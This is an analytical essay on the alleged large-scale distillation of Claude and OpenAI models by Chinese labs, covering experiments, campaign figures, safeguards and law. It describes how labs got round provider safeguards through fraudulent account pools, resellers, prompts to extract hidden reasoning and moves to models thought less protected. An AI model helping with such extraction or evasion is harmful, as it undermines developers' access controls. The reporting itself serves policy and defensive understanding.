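Lambert and Millidge argue that a teacher's answers give a student model a starting point by showing it what long reasoning looks like, and that the large improvements come afterward, from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. Millidge adds that a developer without a teacher can have its model attempt each problem many times and fine-tune it on the best attempts, which works but wastes some computing power. He cites R1-Zero as evidence that the starting point is unnecessary.

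The experiments support this account's claims that reinforcement learning is necessary for the best results and can begin without a teacher, but they don't show that a good starting point is only a minor convenience. In Hu and colleagues' tests, practice alone stayed well behind copying, and in Javaheri and colleagues' tests, the students that began with a teacher's answers finished ahead. Perhaps longer practice would have closed these gaps. Millidge says that getting a first foothold on a problem is rarely what holds reinforcement learning back, and that varied training environments and reliable checking of answers matter more. He has trained models, so his view deserves some weight, but it is a practitioner's testimony, like the Chinese engineers' remarks.

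CNAS replies that a teacher model can still grade the student's attempts. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert answers that such graders are messy and don't improve performance much, and that Chinese labs couldn't afford to use a model as expensive as Claude Fable 5 this way. That judgement depends on current prices and methods, which can change.

His most surprising claim, that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, rests on the experience of the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo, who had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest available models and often found that a smaller one worked better. Other research gives reasons to believe him. One is the capacity gap in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, though it appears when the student is much weaker than the teacher. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) argues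 that a dataset's value for distillation depends on how well it fits the particular student. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), three teachers trained copies of the same 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on a few hundred articles. The student of a reasoning model wrote better summaries than the student of a much larger model (75.1 points against 71.0), but the larger model's student was better at classifying articles (66.3 against 55.3 and 57.8 for the other two). The larger model's student had also trained on extra generated data, so the size of the teacher wasn't the only difference.

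If Lambert is right, denying a rival the newest model hinders it less than CNAS fears, because the rival can do much of its distillation with older or open models. He notes that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, two leading Chinese models, came out too early to have benefited much from distilling Fable 5. Their developers may still have gained much from Claude in general. When asked, some Chinese models respond that they are Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on its text. He expects the effect of distillation to keep falling as reinforcement learning accounts for more of the final performance.

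A weak teacher doesn't necessarily hold its student back, either, and once the student starts to practise by itself, the teacher no longer limits it. Interconnected asserts that a student can never be more capable than its teacher, and suggests that letting rivals distil might therefore keep them behind. But Busbridge and colleagues saw some students finish with a lower loss than their teachers. In the Interconnects post, Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

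Much of this disagreement is about wording. CNAS says that distillation lets China "remain an even faster follower", which is a claim about speed. Lambert and Millidge accept that distillation helps but deny that Chinese progress depends on it. Both positions can be true if distillation saves a lab some months that it could otherwise make up. The remaining disagreement is over whether a lag of some months matters, and whether it would grow with each generation if the access ended.

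### The gap between American and Chinese models

In October 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It tracks the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. By November 2025 it had widened to about 9. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. The earlier values are approximate because SCSP estimated them by eye from a chart.

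SCSP recognises Chinese engineering gains and warns that "convergence does not establish causation". Its figures show the gap between American and Chinese models at its narrowest when DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of obtaining its models' reasoning traces for R1, but DeepSeek had also shown with R1-Zero that it could train a reasoning model through reinforcement learning alone. The gap then widened over a year in which Chinese labs were still distilling, if CNAS is right about how common the practice is. That doesn't prove that distillation had stopped working, because American models were improving too and the gap might have been wider without it. CNAS faces the same difficulty in explaining why Chinese models lag less on science and coding benchmarks than on abstract puzzles. Their developers may have distilled the practical skills or cared more about them.

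An effective cut-off would come closer to the missing experiment than any of these comparisons. Interconnected predicts that a cut-off would hurt independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax more than labs inside large companies, which have their own users' data. If only the independent labs then fell behind, the gap would roughly measure what distillation had given them. But this comparison would need labs that didn't distil, and Anthropic has since accused operators linked to Alibaba, one of those large companies, of running the biggest distillation campaign of all.

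## What the reported campaigns took from Claude and GPT

Comparing labs that distilled with labs that didn't requires knowing which ones did, and almost all the public information on that comes from the companies whose models the labs allegedly used. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can see which accounts queried their models, how often and about what, but outsiders can't check those records. The three companies also compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic supports American limits on chip sales to China and says distillation undermines them.

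### DeepSeek, from R1 to the February memo

David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, told Fox News in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" DeepSeek had built its model from knowledge distilled out of OpenAI's models (Wildeford and Bearman, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1's release that month, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

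In a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work. According to Reuters' quotations from the memo, carried by The News International, OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically for distillation. The quoted passages don't include the number of exchanges. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

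If OpenAI is right about the code, DeepSeek employees intended to distil. The memo is weaker evidence about R1 itself, because it concerns later activity and the training of DeepSeek's next models. But in a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, the FBI and the American cyber-defence agency CISA dated DeepSeek's activity to at least late 2024, before R1 came out, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory.

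Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. He cited DeepSeek's paper, which he said describes how the company used external data to improve the model. But the paper acknowledges only one thing about OpenAI, that answers from its models had appeared in web pages, which is different from querying OpenAI's API for training data.

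### February 2026: Anthropic and Google

Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of exchanging a total of more than 16 million messages and replies with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so any use by these firms from there broke its rules, whatever they did with the answers.

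MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, focused on tool use and agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software by itself. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered a wider range, including data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were fewer and more varied. Some drew out Claude's reasoning, some had it grade answers against a list of criteria, and others had it write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these alternatives to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. If so, DeepSeek used some of Claude's output to teach its models a behavior that Anthropic would not have wanted to teach and that did not make them more capable.

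Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible, based on IP addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure the accounts used, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. The metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the dates of the traffic with its published product plans. Anthropic detected this campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

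That switch is relevant to Lambert's claim that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. MiniMax evidently expected the newer model to be worth having, but it had little to lose by trying it, and Anthropic didn't report whether MiniMax kept the results.

Google's report the same month was vaguer. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, it described one campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, a figure Lawfare also gives. It blamed companies and researchers who wanted a competitive edge, which could mean a Chinese lab, an American start-up or a university group.

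### September 2026: seven laboratories

In late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave a much larger account covering seven Chinese labs. The table compares the September figures with those from February.

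| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | Over 400,000 | Improved versions of its own users' sessions, grading |
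| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces, answers to customers' requests |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days, June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, data cleaning, grading, cyber skills |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces, answers to customers' requests |
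| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Other users' exchanges with Claude, which it bought |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Exchanges between other users and American models |

The counts published in September add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times February's total. Alibaba made up four fifths of them, about the same share as MiniMax had in February. DeepSeek went from a total of 150,000 exchanges in February's count to about 860,000 a day. At its peak, Alibaba was making nearly three million exchanges a day. At that rate, it would have taken about 13 minutes to match the 26,000 or so replies that Anthropic collected from each OpenAI model in the 2025 exercise.

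In February the companies mostly targeted coding and tool use, with some attempts on reasoning. By the summer, four of the seven were collecting Claude's reasoning traces, which the earlier experiments suggest are much better training data than answers alone. Anthropic says Alibaba turned traces from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 into examples for supervised fine-tuning and used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

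Zhipu used Claude to clean reasoning traces it had already collected, score and filter other training data, write new tasks with solutions and tests, and judge other models' outputs. Anthropic attributed about three million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, most of them for cleaning traces. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu also sought the ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It built practice challenges from public data and had another American company's top model solve them, while Claude Opus 4.6 mainly graded the solutions.

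Xiaomi sent conversations between its own MiMo models and their users to Claude, then kept Claude's versions for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the traffic began just as a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to gather those conversations.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude without telling them and passed off the answers as coming from their own models. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek forwarded requests from selected users who reached its models through outside coding tools.

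If Anthropic is right, some people who thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek that summer were getting answers from Claude. A buyer who judged Moonshot's progress from those answers would have overestimated it, even if Moonshot had learned nothing from Claude.

### What the counts leave out

An exchange is one request and one reply, and the number of exchanges is a poor guide to the amount of training data. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 150 times the roughly one million prompts that Lambert considers usual for a fine-tuning set. If each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as he assumed for the February campaigns, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, hundreds of times as many as in DeepSeek's R1 set.

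Some of the excess probably comes from how exchanges are counted. An agent working on a long task sends a new request after every step, so one task can take 100 exchanges or more. If the average were 100, Alibaba would have collected about 1.5 million tasks, close to Lambert's figure. Each request would also repeat most of the earlier conversation, so a token estimate that treated the requests as separate texts would count the same words many times.

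Other exchanges never became training examples. Alibaba's staff used Claude to help build internal infrastructure and research new model architectures, which is ordinary engineering assistance. Forwarded requests served customers, whether or not anybody saved them. Zhipu's cleaning requests improved data it had already collected, so counting both the original exchange and the cleaning would count one example twice.

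The totals also leave out some material. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. Anthropic says MiniMax secretly owned a service that resold access to Claude and OpenAI's models. Because the service didn't offer MiniMax's own models, Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted the customers' exchanges. In both cases the training data would come from people who had no part in a campaign and made normal-looking requests.

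Anthropic also says its own research found that distillation can significantly improve the targeted skills with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It published that claim without model sizes, scores or a comparison with a student trained without the teacher's outputs, so the claim adds little to the controlled experiments on how much a student gains.

### OpenAI and Moonshot

*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 30 September that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. OpenAI's own description was narrower, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI described a coordinated attempt in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning and called this "consistent with adversarial distillation".

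The activity began on 1 July at a low volume. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that used one extraction pattern. It later found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users, and said it had stopped the campaign completely by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core group of the users to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that all the operators were a single actor. It didn't say how many users belonged to the core group, which models they targeted, or how often they succeeded.

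The 16,000 requests are far fewer than the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot from May to July, partly because OpenAI counted only one type of request over two days, while Anthropic counted everything. If all 16,000 had produced a full reasoning trace, Moonshot would have had a useful training set, 16 times the size of the one in *s1* and about half the size of the largest that Guha and colleagues tested. But OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful", so Moonshot could have obtained anywhere from zero to 16,000 traces.

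The timing of these requests also limits what they could have contributed. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests that OpenAI's models may have helped to train Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it says was released on 16 July. The big spikes in requests came more than a week later, so they could have helped a later model but not K3. The earlier requests were few and began only two weeks before the release. Moonshot might have collected OpenAI outputs before July, but OpenAI's post describes no such collection. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied in July that K3 came from distillation, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models in this way.

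The White House had accused Moonshot of making K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to a summary of its statement by the security firm Aviatrix. Anthropic's September account doesn't support this. Anthropic said that the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, and that only one distillation case involved Fable or the more capable Mythos class. The only attempts to distill Fable that it described were Zhipu's. Either the government had evidence that Anthropic didn't publish, or it named the wrong model.

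### From access to training

The accusers' best evidence is account records, which show who sent the requests. A payment method or network address can connect thousands of accounts to one organisation, and request metadata can point to an employee. But these links can mislead. Anthropic found that some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same resellers served all three companies. An exchange from a shared account may therefore belong to any of them.

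Even perfect attribution would not show what the company did with the answers. Engineers at AI companies also use rival models for benchmarking and safety work, as OpenAI said its engineers had done with Claude before GPT-5. Nor does an extraction attempt prove that a rival is training a model. Tom's Hardware notes that in early July outside researchers were also testing whether they could extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, and that they reported their findings to the companies.

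The text of the requests is better evidence of purpose. Someone who wants help with a program doesn't usually have Claude write its reasoning in a fixed format thousands of times or grade answers in bulk. The SenseTime case comes closest to direct evidence of training. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write the software for its distillation pipeline and launch and monitor training runs. If that is accurate, Anthropic's records include the student model's training code. Anthropic hasn't published any of that code, and the records wouldn't necessarily show how the finished model scored or how it would have scored without distillation.

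Dates can rule out a claim, as they do for the late July spikes and K3, but they are less useful for proving one. Anthropic's comparison of MiniMax's traffic with its product plans strengthens the case that MiniMax was behind the accounts, but it is weaker evidence that the exchanges improved the model. Nearly every lab was working on agentic coding in early 2026, so a plan that included it would often match the traffic by coincidence. The switch to the new Claude model within a day is stronger evidence, since an ordinary customer with a working product would rarely move half its traffic that fast.

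Anthropic points out that a US government testing centre judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Zhipu had sought that skill from American models before releasing it. But Zhipu was presumably also training on its own challenges, so here too nobody outside the company knows how good the model would have been without the American models' answers.

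A Chinese model that claims to be Claude has very likely trained on text in which something called itself Claude. That text could have come from a distillation campaign, but it could also have come from a public dataset, a purchased transcript or one of the many web pages where people paste their conversations. A handful of such passages might be enough, because stating a name takes no ability, so the claim isn't evidence of how much else the model learned. Developers can also train a model to stop making the claim, so a model that gives the right name may have learned just as much.

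If a company forwards customers' questions to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, the answer "I am Claude" may also come from Claude itself. If the developer has published the model's weights, a tester can rule this out by running the model on their own computer and asking the same question.

IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that similar outputs alone don't establish that one company trained on another's. Still, the different kinds of evidence support each other. Unless Anthropic has badly misread or misreported its own records, there is strong evidence that several Chinese labs collected Claude's outputs in large amounts and meant to train on them. There is much less evidence that those outputs explain a particular model's performance. Moonshot's denial is compatible with most of the evidence, since a company can truthfully deny that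 a model came from distillation and still have used another model's answers in part of its training.

### October 2026: what happened when access tightened

Anthropic's new safeguards were a first test of whether a developer can reduce distillation by limiting access. In a post on 12 October, the company said the number of reasoning tokens extracted from Claude was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", as Reuters quoted it in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic had restricted how reasoning data could move between accounts, added an automatic filter for extraction attempts, and banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start.

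Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the reduction. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the evidence comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and that the company doesn't know how long the measures will hold against new techniques. The figure can only include extraction that Anthropic has detected or estimated, so an undetected campaign using a new method would make the reduction look larger than it was. The claim also covers only reasoning tokens, so it doesn't show how many ordinary answers, grades and cleaned examples rivals still obtained.

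A 99% cut also matters less when the starting volume is so high. Alibaba made nearly three million exchanges on its busiest day. If each had yielded a reasoning trace, a 99% cut would leave about 30,000 a day, almost as many as the largest set Guha and colleagues tested. Matching the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for R1 would take 27 days, or less than three days with a 90% cut. These are worst-case figures, since Alibaba presumably couldn't keep up its peak rate while Anthropic was closing its accounts. But a rival that wants a starting set for its own reinforcement learning needs far less than the summer's campaigns collected. The reduction would hurt Chinese labs most if they really needed trillions of tokens.

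The safeguards also affect honest customers. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block, even when Claude returns no answer, to make repeated attempts expensive. It says the filters block fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests, and that it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Several developers had to change how their software works with Claude. A company demonstrating its model to a rival under the same rules would face the same trade-off between preventing extraction and allowing legitimate use, because a test that asks for a lot of reasoning on hard problems resembles an extraction attempt.

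The Information reported in October, citing people with direct knowledge, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. According to IBTimes UK's summary, the sources said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the labs towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. The three companies had not confirmed this when IBTimes UK published its article, and no one has released records that would settle it.

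There is a better-documented precedent, though it also comes from Anthropic. When Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills, it started with Fable but gave up on it because the safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says it saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model expressly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. If the Astra report is also true, Anthropic could have cut extraction from Claude by 99% while Chinese labs lost much less than that. Anthropic's figures would look the same either way. Testing how much Chinese labs depend on American models would require every leading American developer to tighten access at about the same time, and the labs would still have the transcripts they had already saved.

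### The documents Reuters reviewed

In November Reuters published a review of more than 300 of Chinese organisations' own academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The Straits Times carried it as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Reuters concluded that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use in China, with companies building software to automate it and hiring people to prepare the data.

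Unlike most of the accusations, the documents include statements by the developers themselves that they trained a student on a particular teacher's outputs. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages, about ten times as many as in *s1*, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to organise such work.

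These papers confirm that the practice is common and fairly open, but they describe research projects. Alibaba's paper shows that its staff trained some Qwen models on OpenAI's outputs, but it doesn't show that the main Qwen releases depended on those outputs. The projects also used thousands of examples, far fewer than the millions of exchanges in the September report, so the papers can't confirm the scale of the campaigns. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

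A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation suits developers who are short of computing power because a team can keep the answer to one expensive query to an American model and train on it repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for more advanced companies to make the next breakthrough.

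When American officials complained about distillation at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called it a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Government documents encourage Chinese industry to use distillation to make AI cheaper, but don't instruct anyone to distil American models.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has achieved. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave Reuters a measurement. Chinese developers seem unsure how ordinary use of a foreign model differs from the organised collection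 of its outputs for training. According to one person familiar with the discussions, they have asked their industry regulator for guidance.

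## Whether distilling a rival's model is theft

That regulator will find little settled law to guide it. A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin Global that American AI companies had lobbied their government instead of suing because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough to sue over. In October 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would have a federal standards agency develop a definition of distillation with the industry, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

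People on both sides use "theft" and "distillation" for four different acts: training one model on another's outputs, breaking a provider's terms, getting access under a false identity, and taking something that belongs to someone else. A company can do one of these without the others, and they are not equally wrong.

### Four different acts

Nobody in the dispute objects to every case of training on another model's outputs. CNAS points out that OpenAI offers tools that let business customers distil its models into versions of their own. The American agencies that warned about Chinese distillation in September also called distillation a legitimate research technique. Even *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a hostile report in China's state-run Global Times, acknowledges this.

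Breaking a provider's terms is a breach of contract. According to Toner, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all classed the Chinese use they reported in February as such a breach. A provider can close the account or sue for its losses, but to quantify those losses it would have to show how much the student model gained, which nobody has measured for a leading model.

A laboratory that uses a false identity to get a Claude account deceives Anthropic, whatever it does with the answers. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

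It is hardest to prove that the rival took something the developer owned, because after distillation the developer still has its weights and the rival still doesn't. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms have also given customers ownership of the text they receive, while limiting how they may use it. The better argument concerns trade secrets. Toner says that if distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data, it could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. American trade-secret law protects only information that its owner has tried to keep secret, so an answer that any paying customer can get is a poor candidate. The law allows reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as improper. Hidden reasoning that a rival extracts through false accounts is therefore a much better candidate, but no court has tested the idea because the companies haven't sued.

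### How Washington draws the line

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, set out the White House's position in memorandum NSTM-4 on 23 April 2026. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models and, as Newsday reported, of exploiting American expertise. He objected to the scale of the distillation and the lack of permission. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article that favours sanctions, the memorandum promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practice, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

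A bill in Congress has a much more detailed definition. As introduced on 15 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of three things:

- get around the owner's access, identity or location controls
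- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to train another model

The government could infer the purpose of queries from their volume, their concentration on particular skills, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule. Training on a model's outputs with its owner's permission is not an attack.

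The bill has "theft" in its title but doesn't settle whether anybody owns a model's answers. It counts a developer as a model's owner even if the developer has only contractual rights to restrict access. It also lists model weights among the things extraction attacks acquire, although distillation can't acquire them. If the bill became law, the State Department would investigate and publish a list of attackers, a committee of officials would decide whether to restrict exports to them, and the president could freeze their American assets.

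Critics think the definition is too broad. The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes their objection that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and they want a public summary of the evidence against everyone on the list.

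According to Caixin Global, the American security agencies' joint advisory of 8 September named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. It said that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of their activities, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The public evidence on how much student models gain from distillation doesn't support so strong a claim. The advisory recommended better detection, changes to how models respond to suspect requests, and more sharing of intelligence, but imposed no penalties.

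### Four hard cases

The table applies these distinctions to four cases, with Anthropic's allegations for comparison.

| Case | Breaks terms? | False identity? | Takes something owned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory distils its own model | No | No | No |
| An American laboratory trains on a Chinese open-weight model | Only if the licence forbids it | No | Probably not |
| An academic trains on answers from a paid account | Depends on the terms | No | Probably not |
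| A rival keeps transcripts from an agreed demonstration and trains on them | Only if the agreement forbids it | No | Perhaps, if the agreement made them confidential |
| The campaigns Anthropic alleges | Yes | Yes | Unsettled; the case is strongest for hidden reasoning |

A laboratory that distils its own model does nothing wrong on any of these counts, so distillation itself can't be what makes a campaign wrong.

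The American laboratory has permission as long as the licence allows training, and many Chinese open-weight models have permissive licences. But some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China (2026). An American company that ignored such a licence would breach it, but H.R. 8283 would not apply, because it protects only closed models with American owners.

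Taking "theft" literally would also cause trouble for American companies. If Anthropic is right that Alibaba trained Qwen on Claude's reasoning, anyone who distils from Qwen is indirectly training on some of Claude's outputs. If those outputs were stolen property, the many American companies that build on Chinese models might be using stolen goods. The bill doesn't treat them that way, since it covers whoever queried the closed model.

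Toner says that academic distillation is common and that people largely accept it, provided the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor. The Stanford team behind Alpaca barred commercial use of its model partly because OpenAI's terms forbade competing models. Under the bill as introduced, much would depend on the exact wording of the terms. A professor in Toronto who paid for an account in her own name and fine-tuned a small model on the answers, against terms that ban all such training, would meet the definition of an attacker and could appear on the public list. The list covers only foreigners, so it could not include a professor in Boston who did the same. A House committee has since amended the bill, which may have narrowed this.

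A rival at an agreed demonstration has given its real name and has permission to be there. If the agreement says nothing about training, the rival breaks no promise by training on the transcripts, though the developer might reasonably feel that the rival abused the invitation.

### The charge of a double standard

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory on 9 September. Chen and Li quote its spokesperson as calling distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and the American complaint a double standard. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. This is compatible with what Chinese officials said in Chengdu in July about acting against intellectual-property theft, but neither statement defines when distillation becomes theft.

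The ministry's defence of the method doesn't answer the charge about false accounts, but American officials and companies invite that defence by calling the whole activity a "distillation attack". Lambert objects that the word "attack" condemns an ordinary method. Similarly, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others asked policymakers in a joint letter on 24 July, summarised by Caixin Global, not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorised data collection, and to address the latter through targeted legal and commercial rules. The companies have an interest in the question, since Meta publishes open models and Nvidia sells chips to the people who build on them. "Account fraud" would describe the alleged conduct more accurately without implicating researchers.

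CNAS avoids "attack" and uses "adversarial distillation", but its definition requires that the work serve a foreign adversary. A French start-up that used the same false accounts to train its own model would fall outside it. That may make sense for national-security policy, but it means the term depends partly on who did the distilling.

In July the Chinese ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. If those models were open and their licences allowed it, distilling them isn't comparable to using false accounts. But the ministry is right that H.R. 8283 is one-sided, because the bill wouldn't cover an American company that used false accounts to distil a closed Chinese model.

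A more uncomfortable argument for American developers is that they trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Toner says their training data includes trillions of words scraped from the internet and other sources. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The judge in effect treated training on a text and obtaining it as separate questions. By the same reasoning, training on Claude's answers might be acceptable even if a Chinese laboratory's use of false accounts to get them was not.

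Anthropic can reply that the laboratories it accuses broke terms that bound every customer, whereas the books' authors had no contract with it. That difference matters legally but counts for less morally, because an author who never had the chance to refuse seems no less wronged than a company that wrote its refusal into a contract. This doesn't excuse lying to get an account, but it weakens the claim that learning from somebody else's text is theft in itself.

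### Threats and results by December 2026

The United States doesn't appear to have imposed any sanctions over distillation so far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese model makers with them in July (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The list restricts exports of American technology to the foreign organisations on it. In mid-November Hansen, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), was still urging the government to list companies over distillation and Congress to pass H.R. 8283. The House committees' report of 20 November also only recommended penalties.

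H.R. 8283 passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April but apparently still awaits a vote of the full House. Just Security suggested that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. If it is not enacted before the new Congress sits in January, it will lapse, though its backers could reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the committee vote suggests that the bill has support in both parties.

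According to CNAS, putting a company on the Entity List may not stop American providers from serving it, because the Commerce Department doesn't treat answers sent over an API as a controlled export. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Anthropic says it still had millions of exchanges with Claude in the summer of 2026.

Trump and Xi had a friendly hour-long meeting on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On the same day, a new American rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the rule could delay the next models from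 Zhipu and Moonshot. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over this rule as well, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

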